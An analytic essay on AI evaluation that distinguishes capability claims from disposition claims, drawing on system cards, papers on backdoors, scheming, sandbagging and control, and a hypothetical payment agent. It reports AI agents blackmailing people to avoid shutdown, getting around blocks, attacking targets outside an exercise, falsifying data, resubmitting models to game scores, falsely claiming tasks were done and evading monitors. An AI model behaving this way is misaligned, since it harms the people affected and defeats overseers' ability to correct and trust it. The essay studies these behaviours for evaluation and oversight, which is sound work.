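Agarwal defines alignment entirely by which outputs a system gives for which inputs. This replaces a claim about the system's disposition with the claim that its output is acceptable for every possible input. The definition covers behaviour both in tests and outside them, since every circumstance reaches a language model as some input. Selective would count as misaligned because it gives unacceptable outputs on real orders.

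Agarwal's definition leaves out how a system responds when developers change it. Two models could give identical outputs for every input but have different parameters, and the same further training might remove an unwanted behaviour from one and not the other. This difference matters for corrigibility, but both models must have the same alignment score under the definition.

It also requires a specification that states which outputs are acceptable for each input, and nobody has written one for alignment in general. In the one-parameter example, the specification allows a system to fail on 5% of inputs and does not limit the harm those failures do. An agent that repaired 95% of faults safely and leaked every card number in the other 5% would pass such a test.

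### What tests can rule out, and what other evidence adds

These objections narrow the claims, but finite behavioural tests still cannot single out one disposition by themselves, because some other disposition would always produce the same record. They can rule out many, including Careless and Selective. The bad dispositions that varied testing does not rule out depend on cues nobody thought to vary, and how worrying they are depends on how likely training was to produce them.

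Evidence from a model's internals could distinguish dispositions that produce the same behaviour in tests. Selective has to track whether an order number begins with TEST, which an honest agent doesn't need to do. If researchers found that this information affected what an agent did with card numbers, they would have reason to suspect it even if it had passed every test.

Srivastava shows how to use an imperfect probe for this purpose. Suppose a probe correctly flags 80% of the jobs on which a dangerous internal state is active, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 8% of real jobs, the share on which the state is active is

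(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%.

This assumes that researchers have a sample of real jobs and know the probe's accuracy on them, which is hard to establish. If the probe flags 8% of harmless jobs rather than 5%, the same result could occur even if the dangerous state was never active. Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy on models with planted behaviour, and a disposition that arose by accident might look different inside the model.

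Developers can also try to make the cues harder for a model to use. Santos-Grueiro trained two open models to make it harder for probes to read, from a chosen part of the model, whether it was in a test-like situation. The models had three planted faults: agreeing with a user's false scientific beliefs, writing insecure code after a trigger, and leaking memorised private data. The training could suppress all three without measurably reducing the models' usefulness on the tasks. But in the insecure-code case, the probe could still read the cue after the bad behaviour stopped. In some runs, a fault disappeared as the training pressure increased and then came back. Santos-Grueiro warns that a probe's failure to find a cue doesn't prove alignment, since the information may be elsewhere or in a form the probe cannot read.

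Training history is another kind of evidence. If a developer's records show that orders beginning with TEST never appeared in training, and that no reward depended on them, Selective becomes less plausible. This assumes that the records are complete and that people can tell from them what a model has learned. Srivastava cites work in which researchers created hidden triggers without any poisoned training examples, so a search for suspicious data could miss them. A record of safety training isn't conclusive either. Santos-Grueiro describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which bad behaviour tied to a trigger persisted through common safety training methods.

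If the payment company rents its agent's model from a developer, it can observe the agent's behaviour and vary its tests, but it has to rely on the developer for evidence about the model's internals and training.

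## Which inferences between the three claims hold

It would save the payment company a lot of work if correct repairs also showed that the agent was skilled, or that it was safe. Inferences like these are sometimes sound, but each needs a further condition:

| Inference | What would make it valid | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct, so the system has the capability | Reliable success on fresh tasks, with every attempt counted | A lucky or memorised repair |
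| The outputs are correct, so the system's dispositions are safe | The system had real chances to do harm and could not tell that anyone would check | An agent that behaves well only because engineers read everything it writes |
| The system knows what is harmful, so it will avoid harm | Evidence that it acts on its own judgement in situations like these | An agent that calls a payment fraudulent when asked, but approves it while working |
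| The output is harmful, so the system has a bad disposition | The system had the skill and information to do better, and its errors follow a pattern that a bad aim would explain | An agent that deletes records because it mistyped a file name |
| The system lacks a dangerous capability, so it is safe | The harm requires that capability, and a thorough search under realistic conditions did not find it | An agent too weak to break into the bank that still wrecks the company's own database |

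### From correct outputs to a capability

Someone who sees only a system's best work can easily overrate it. Suppose an agent that lacks a skill has a 2% chance of passing a test by luck. If it can make 150 attempts and hand over whichever one passes, the chance that it will have something to hand over is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The repair may be correct, and an engineer who needs only this repair can use it. But if she wants to know whether the agent could do the next one, she also has to see the failed attempts.

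### From correct outputs to safe dispositions

Correct repairs are evidence against misconduct only if misconduct would have made a repair incorrect, and often it wouldn't. The agent could write a flawless repair and also copy card numbers with a separate command that no test of the repair would detect.

Harm can also come from a combination of outputs that are each correct, such as a routine that backs up customer records and another that lets a supplier read the backups.

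An agent that was waiting for an unguarded moment would produce correct repairs as well.

### From capability to safe dispositions

A capable model knows a lot about what people consider harmful, but it may not act on that knowledge. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models do. The researchers describe a situation to a model and ask it, as an outside observer, which action is right. They then make the model the agent in the same situation and log what it does. The difference between its judgement and its action is the *judgement-action gap*, which psychologists have long studied in people.

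*SEAM* (2026) found such a gap in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers paired each harmful task with a nearly identical harmless one and asked the agents whether to stop. Agents that reasoned before answering chose to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of the harmless ones. They could tell the two apart, but they still confirmed harmful actions when they carried out the tasks.

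Where the relevant fact appears seems to be part of the explanation. When about to confirm, agents judged that they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Having the fact on the current screen also reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points. An agent that knows the right answer may therefore act wrongly because it doesn't use what it read earlier, rather than because it accepts the harm.

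Other cases look worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which agents from all the leading developers blackmailed employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although their users had asked for nothing harmful. Lynch and colleagues designed the experiment's fictional company to create conflict, so the 96% does not measure how often agents blackmail people in ordinary work. *Principled Under Pressure* adds that some models acknowledged in their reasoning that they were violating an ethical rule and then went ahead, which rules out ignorance as a general explanation.

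A weaker inference in the opposite direction holds. An agent that can't tell harmful tasks from harmless ones can't reliably avoid the harmful ones, however good its other dispositions are. When the agents in *SEAM* answered without reasoning first, they chose to stop on 62–73% of harmful tasks but also on 38–44% of harmless ones. A company that relied on their judgement would lose a good deal of legitimate work and still let through about a third of the harmful tasks.

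### From a harmful output to a bad disposition

If the payment agent deletes a week of transaction records, it may have been hiding something or may have typed the wrong file name.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to distinguish systematic failures from accidents when testers can repeat a task. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that comes from inconsistency. If the correct refund is £100, an agent that always pays £110 has a bias of 10, no variance and a mean squared error of 100. An agent that pays £90 half the time and £110 the other half has no bias, because it is right on average, but its variance and mean squared error are both 100. The paper compares errors that are mostly bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and errors that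 are mostly variance to industrial accidents. In one artificial environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew larger. If this also holds for real agents, accidents would make up a growing share of their failures.

I don't think this calculation can identify a bad disposition by itself. The agent that always pays £110 may have an outdated price list. And an agent that steals rarely, in response to a cue nobody has noticed, would look inconsistent. The company could learn more by correcting the price list and seeing whether the overpayments continue, or by checking whether they all go to the same customer.

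An agent may also fail even when it has the right information and no bad aim. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers used the agents' own reports and internal activity to estimate what the agents had represented about their situation, then compared this with their moves. The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. The researchers caution that these measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of any particular failure.

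### From a missing capability to safety

Developers can use a lack of capability as a substitute for alignment. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sketches a simple rule for this. If tests suggest that the next model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may train it. If the model might be able to cause one, the developer must have good evidence that it wouldn't try. Hubinger thought that developers in 2023 could mostly rely on the first part of the rule, but expected this to stop working as models improved.

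The rule depends on tests that would find the capability if it existed. Training a model on the dangerous task is a more thorough test than asking it to perform the task, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives reasons why training can fail too, even if the model is not deliberately underperforming. A model might do best with a strategy that no human would use, and then training it to imitate human demonstrations would not bring out its full ability. Or the training might need more examples than the testers have.

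The rule also depends on forecasting, because the developer must decide before the next model exists. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often assume that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability appears. If one appears suddenly, a developer who relied on the previous model's weakness will have trained the new model without evidence about its dispositions.

Even where a missing capability is real, it only prevents harms that require it. An agent needs very little skill to delete a database.

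### When checking outputs is enough

People sometimes don't need to know whether a system is aligned, because they know what its output will do before it takes effect. This requires checking every consequential output before it is used, against a specification that covers everything that matters. The check must work even if the output's author is dishonest.

A proof written in Lean comes close to meeting these conditions. Suppose a mathematician has read the formal statement and agrees that it expresses her theorem. An AI system that she doesn't trust at all then supplies a proof, and Lean's kernel accepts it. She can use the theorem whatever the system was trying to do, because the proof can only establish the statement. The accepted proof doesn't make the system safe in other respects. If the system had internet access while it searched for the proof, she hasn't checked what it did there.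 She also can't make it hand over a proof that it has found and is withholding.

The payment agent meets none of the conditions. While looking for a fault, it opens files, installs software and sends requests to other computers, and these actions take effect before an engineer reads the final repair. The specification that no customer pays twice does not cover confidentiality. An engineer reviewing the repair is also far easier to deceive than Lean's kernel.

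The company could come closer to the mathematician's position by giving the agent a copy of the program with invented customer records and no network connection, and accepting only the text of the repair from it. An engineer should then test the repair herself, because agents' reports can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers worked with agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't.

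Reviewing an agent's plan in advance is a weaker safeguard, because a plan usually leaves decisions for later. An agent could do harm while following a harmless-sounding plan such as "Find out why customers are paying twice, then fix the cause", because what it does will depend on what it finds. Anyone who approves the plan is trusting the agent's future judgement, and therefore its dispositions. The company could require approval for each decision, but it would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

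Some finished outputs are also too hard to understand. If a system designs a strand of DNA to produce a useful protein, biologists may be able to confirm that the strand produces the protein but not that it does nothing else. People who hope to control very powerful systems by reviewing their plans would face both difficulties. They would have to understand plans they couldn't have made themselves, and many of the important decisions would come after the review.

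### Output-focused and process-focused evaluation

Most people judge a piece of work by looking at both the work and its source. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls these *output-focused* and *process-focused* evaluation. A physicist could check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by following its arguments. Someone without the training could instead consider the authors' reputations and whether other experts had reviewed the book.

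Process-focused evaluation uses claims about a system to support a claim about its output. If a system can do a task and is disposed to do it properly, its output is probably correct. Both conditions are necessary, because a system that meets only one may still produce a wrong output through incompetence or dishonesty.

The two kinds of evaluation are often hard to separate. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging the story, but also assuming that Bob couldn't invent such a good one. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

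Carlsmith also describes a manager whose review process catches an employee's innocent mistakes but not faults the employee hides on purpose. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest payment agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its changes and the engineer catches 90% of these. A saboteur hides a serious fault in every change, and she catches only 20%. If there is a 1% chance that the agent is a saboteur, a change she approves has about a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, and possible sabotage accounts for four-fifths of that risk. Evidence that lowers the chance of sabotage to 0.1% would reduce the risk to about 0.3%, even if she reviewed the code exactly as before.

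Carlsmith thinks AI systems can help people evaluate outputs, for instance by dividing a hard question into easier ones or by arguing opposite sides before a human judge. But he suspects these methods have limits. A large team of untrained online workers would probably still struggle to assess new research in string theory, and expert physicists might similarly struggle to assess superhuman research.

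When people can't judge a system's output, they have to predict its behavior from how it behaves elsewhere. In Carlsmith's example, physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can check answers only at levels 1 and 2. Researchers could train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust its answers on level 3. They could also look inside the system for signs that it is trying to deceive them.

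This prediction fails if the system is *scheming*, which roughly means deliberately misleading people to gain power. A scheming system could answer honestly at levels 1 and 2, where people check its answers, and sabotage level 3. Carlsmith concludes that if process-focused evidence is unreliable when a system is scheming, output checks have to compensate. He is more hopeful about getting safe work from a possible schemer when people can test the work by experiment or check it formally.

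### How capability and disposition tests depend on each other

When testers measure what a model can do, they usually assume that it is trying, which is a claim about its dispositions. To measure how it tends to behave, they usually assume that it can't recognise and manipulate the test, which is a claim about its capabilities. If both assumptions are in doubt, testers can't use either result to justify the assumption behind the other. For example, a model might get a low score on a test of deception by deceiving the testers.

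Hubinger compares three ways of testing a model by what testers have to assume:

- If they simply give the model tasks, they have to assume that it isn't gaming the test.
- If they first train it by rewarding successful attempts, they have to assume that it doesn't deliberately avoid succeeding. A model that never succeeds gives them nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this *exploration hacking*.
- If they train it on worked examples of the same kind as the test questions, a model that wanted to hide its ability would have to control how the training changed it. This is *gradient hacking*, and Hubinger expects it to be too difficult for models until they are well beyond human ability.

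Training on worked examples can therefore avoid the circular reasoning, because testers no longer have to assume that the model is motivated to do well. But people must be able to produce the examples, and the ordinary reasons for failure that Redwood Research describes still apply.

The same training makes the result useless as evidence of the model's dispositions. If engineers train a model to break into a server and it then does so, they learn that it can, but not whether it would have done so without the training.

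To assess a model's dispositions, testers could first check whether it can fake good behaviour. They could train it to tell tests from real work and measure its accuracy. If it still did little better than chance after thorough training, its good behaviour in those tests would be much stronger evidence of its dispositions.

A more capable model might misbehave only after seeing a sign that testers can't produce. Hubinger takes an example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but no tester could supply them. This model is not much of a threat, because it would also stay harmless in real use until somebody found the factors. A model that responded to a more common sign, such as several months of consistent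 news from many independent sources, would be more worrying, because the sign would appear in real use but might not appear in a test.

### How correct research can support a wrong conclusion

An AI company might use its current agents to study whether its next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming.

In their account, agents and human researchers produce many studies, and someone combines these into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company releases that model, which then helps assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect every later one.

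An agent might make a mistake in the study itself, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. The code could run perfectly and the agent could report the results accurately, but the results would be poor evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Bowkis and colleagues think reviewers could miss such errors because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them.

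Other mistakes could arise when someone combines the studies, even if each study is correct about its own uncertainty. Imagine ten studies that each find the next model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and any error would come from that assumption, they are right or wrong together. The chance that all ten are wrong is then 10%, so the last nine studies have added nothing.

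Even a small shared risk makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose one percentage point of each study's 10% chance of being wrong comes from an assumption they all share, and the rest is independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 1%, which is a hundred million times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors because copies of one agent have the same parameters and training, human reviewers have the same biases, and researchers use the same methods and concepts. One example they give is ten papers that all assume the same theory of how language models acquire their behavior. Comparing studies two at a time would not always reveal shared errors. If two fair coins are tossed independently, and a third is placed heads up only when the first two differ, any two of the coins are independent of each other, but any two determine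 the third. Errors in studies could be connected in the same way.

One remedy is to rely on fewer studies, because their connections are easier to see. But if an agent chooses which studies matter most, people have to trust its choice. Another remedy is to map the connections explicitly. Engineers sometimes do this in safety cases, using networks of conditional probabilities, but it helps only with connections that somebody has noticed.

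The company might discover such a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. The problem is more serious when the assessment has to combine more evidence. If one experiment could settle whether a model was scheming, there would be nothing to combine, but nobody has such an experiment.

### The case for automating alignment research

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because the agents he has in mind need only match the best human researchers, and people already have some practice judging work at that level.

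Carlsmith also thinks much alignment research is easy enough to evaluate. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. A lot of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers can test an explanation by making new predictions. He worries more about *conceptual* research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. He accepts that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, so he agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where much of the difficulty is.

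He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's ability to judge the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those people find them. Agents could run a great many experiments like this. The plan depends on whether methods that work on planted errors also work on real ones, which people may find harder to recognise even with help.

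*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports an encouraging result for research with measurable goals. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared their results.

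The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these improvements across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one and ignoring the others. The score excludes benchmarks on which the original model scored below 0.05, because such a low score might show a missing capability rather than a bad disposition.

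The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on another benchmark the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate audit, an AI model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model for up to five turns, and the trained model behaved better than the original in almost every comparison. The audit is better evidence of changed dispositions than the benchmark scores are, because the researchers did not use it to choose the methods. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

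The improvements were partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly damaged a model's abilities, and their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 points.

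Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

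Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. A monitor first searched for suspicious cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 then decided which were cheating. The agents were built on the same model, so it may have excused some cheating that they also treated as acceptable. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of shared error, and the true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%.

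In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The preprint version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, adds that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, because the researchers treated and measured only ten failures.

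## How developers and regulators report capability and disposition

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted access to one model's strongest functions based on a claim about its capabilities, and held back another model based on a claim about its disposition, meaning how it behaved.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern capability, so a model that never attacked anyone could still meet them.

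On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

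Working attacks like these are strong evidence of a capability, because a model can't easily produce them by luck. They are weaker evidence that the model meets the "many" requirement in the first condition, because the published examples come from only a few products.

OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. For everyone else, Astra would be trained to refuse such requests, and software would look for misuse. The restriction therefore depends partly on a disposition, Astra's tendency to refuse. When OpenAI tested this with prompts designed to get around refusals, Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to stop.

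Refusals also don't prevent harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed its additional safety work to prevent both abuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model. To prevent unauthorised actions, it needed evidence about how Astra behaves.

### The evidence about Astra's conduct

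Most of this evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These are some of the failure rates:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or policy warning blocks the task | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
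| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target beside it | Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | Any of several harms, such as an unauthorised payment | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | Serious misconduct | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The results support this for situations like those tested, but alignment also covers untested situations. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on Astra's system card, a critic objects strongly to drawing conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane use. OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

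A result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why that warning matters. AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and submitting malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Astra had never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's own hacking test, which looks rather similar.

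Even the 12% is hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it has recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about whether it would carry out a real attack.

Apollo Research had the same difficulty interpreting good results. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned or misaligned.

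The figures for simulated coding work have another weakness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect misconduct that the monitor missed.

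OpenAI's wording sometimes confuses claims about capability with claims about disposition. It describes its tests of whether models obey restrictions as tests of "baseline capabilities", although they measure how often a model breaks a rule it could have obeyed. Elsewhere it distinguishes the two. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, and OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra *could* evade them. It relies on the conduct tests for its belief that Astra would seldom evade them.

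### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in internal tests it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

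OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task, which may explain part of both changes. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to find the right balance.

OpenAI had evidence of successful attacks for one decision and evidence of misconduct for the other. Releasing the original Astra to the public was harder to justify because it required positive evidence that the model would behave well, which is more difficult to obtain.

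The press accounts of GPT-6.1 give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or compare it with the original. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model's performance on professional work but gives no test results for the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

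Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that the model does not advance the "capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remain low given current safeguards. The same passage lists "high-stakes misalignment risks" among the areas where Anthropic assessed the model's *capabilities*.

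The comparison works fairly well for risks that depend on skill. If Mythos Preview can't help someone build a particular weapon, a model that is no more capable probably can't either. But it doesn't work for misalignment unless the new model's dispositions are also at least as good. Suppose one agent attempts a theft on one job in 10,000 and succeeds half the time, while a less capable agent attempts it on one job in 100 and succeeds 40% of the time. The first steals on one job in 20,000 and the second on one in 250, so the less capable agent steals 80 times as often.

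*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that Anthropic used the capability comparison to justify not writing a new risk report, so Opus 4.8 inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment separately. The critique argues that this assessment is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence supports, partly because of evaluation awareness and the use of AI models as judges, but the critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

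Two later cards treat the claims more separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does not advance the capability frontier either, but rates its alignment risk as "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues both that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low, and that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties.

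"Alignment risk" still depends on more than a model's disposition, because limited capabilities or outside safeguards can also keep the risk low. Anthropic's rating of "very low alignment risk" may therefore not support the conclusion that a model is well aligned, especially if a customer plans to give it more tools.

A model's dispositions can also distort an assessment of its capabilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi discusses a costly 24-hour study in which the model failed some experiments, partly because it sat idle for hours. He argues that a competent user would have stepped in, so these failures are weak evidence of what such a user could get from the model.

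### Meta's report on Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates the claims more clearly, with different sections for capabilities and propensities. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code, and Meta has released it for anyone to download.

Meta reports four assessments of hacking skill and nine of chemical and biological skill, but only one of disposition, a test of honesty. It also tested whether the model resists correction or seeks power. Meta found nothing concerning but left out the results because it considers this research too immature to interpret.

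On the capability tests, CWM performed at or below the level of similar public models. For example, it solved 10 of 40 hacking competition problems with ten attempts at each, while three other models solved 7 to 11. Meta concludes that releasing CWM adds no frontier risk beyond what already exists. This conclusion is relative to other models and does not imply that CWM lacks dangerous skills. On a practical virology test, for instance, CWM scored 23.8%, about the same as human experts at 22.0%, but the best of the other models scored 40.7%.

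Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain CWM to bring out harmful abilities. But anyone who downloads CWM can retrain it, which could bring out abilities that Meta's testing missed. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking problem instead of solving it, perhaps because of their safety training. The test counts these attempts as failures, but retraining might remove the reluctance and leave the skill.

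The honesty test uses 1,000 scenarios that put pressure on a model to contradict what it knows. Where the testers could establish what CWM knew, its final answers were honest 44.8% of the time. This rose to about 57% when they instructed it to reason through any conflict between the request and its knowledge. Neither figure measures the model's honesty in general, and people who download CWM can give it any instructions they like.

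### The EU's categories

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists capabilities and propensities separately among the sources of "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The capabilities include offensive hacking and evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intentions and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

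The Code counts a lack of reliable performance as a propensity. This doesn't fit the division well, because on Harding and Sharadin's definition a system that can't succeed reliably under any conditions lacks the capability.

A third category includes the tools a model can use and the way people deploy it. The payment company controls many of these, so a developer's report on the model can't show what they are.

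### Verifying values and verifying capabilities

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because people cannot yet verify an AI's values and capabilities well enough to trust its independent judgement.

Verifying an AI's values would mean establishing a disposition claim, which covers how the AI would act across a range of circumstances. Those circumstances would have to include disagreements with the people overseeing it, since its values make the most difference when nobody can overrule it. Ordinary behavioural tests are weak evidence about these cases, particularly if the AI can recognise a test.

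Verifying capabilities would mean showing that the AI's judgement is good. A payment agent with excellent values might still mistake an honest customer for a thief and freeze her account. Testers can measure this kind of error if they know the right answers, but measuring it is much harder on questions where experts disagree.

Good judgement is a reason to trust an AI with good values, but it makes an AI with bad values more dangerous. In OpenAI's framework, greater skill at hacking is a reason for more restrictions. Evidence of capability is therefore not enough to decide whether a system should have more freedom or less.

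### What a criterion for trust has to state

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who decides to deploy an advanced AI system should be able to show why it is safe, what environment it will operate in, and that they understand both. They worry that developers under time pressure will produce safety documents, perhaps with AI help, that look coherent but nobody really understands. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the safety argument, challenge it, predict the effects of changes, and revise their view. They have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

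Barrett and colleagues considered an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into a safety case for its own use. They report that developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models.

The payment company is in much the same position. If it wants to let its agent change the live program without review, it could write down a criterion like this:

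*When this version of the agent repairs the live payment program with its listed tools and permissions, it tries to send card numbers outside the company on fewer than one job in 1,000. The company will accept this at 95% confidence, after at least 3,000 independent and realistic jobs in which the agent could have tried and never did. An outside firm that did not build the agent will design the jobs and examine the records.*

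The criterion first states the claim, which here concerns a disposition. The company needs a separate criterion for whether the agent's repairs work.

The criterion has to state a specific range of circumstances, because a result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold with another. In AISI's tests, clearer instructions about the internet reduced Astra's attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%. The criterion also has to name the model version, because an update can behave worse than the model it replaces, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

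The confidence level and the limit on the failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure could do. If the agent does 10,000 jobs a year, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost ten attempts a year to send out card numbers. A company that can't accept this needs a lower limit and many more tests, or a network that blocks the transfers.

The criterion also has to specify who does the checking and what access they have. OpenAI designed and ran most of the published tests of Astra's conduct. Apollo Research is independent of OpenAI, but it could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days with the model.

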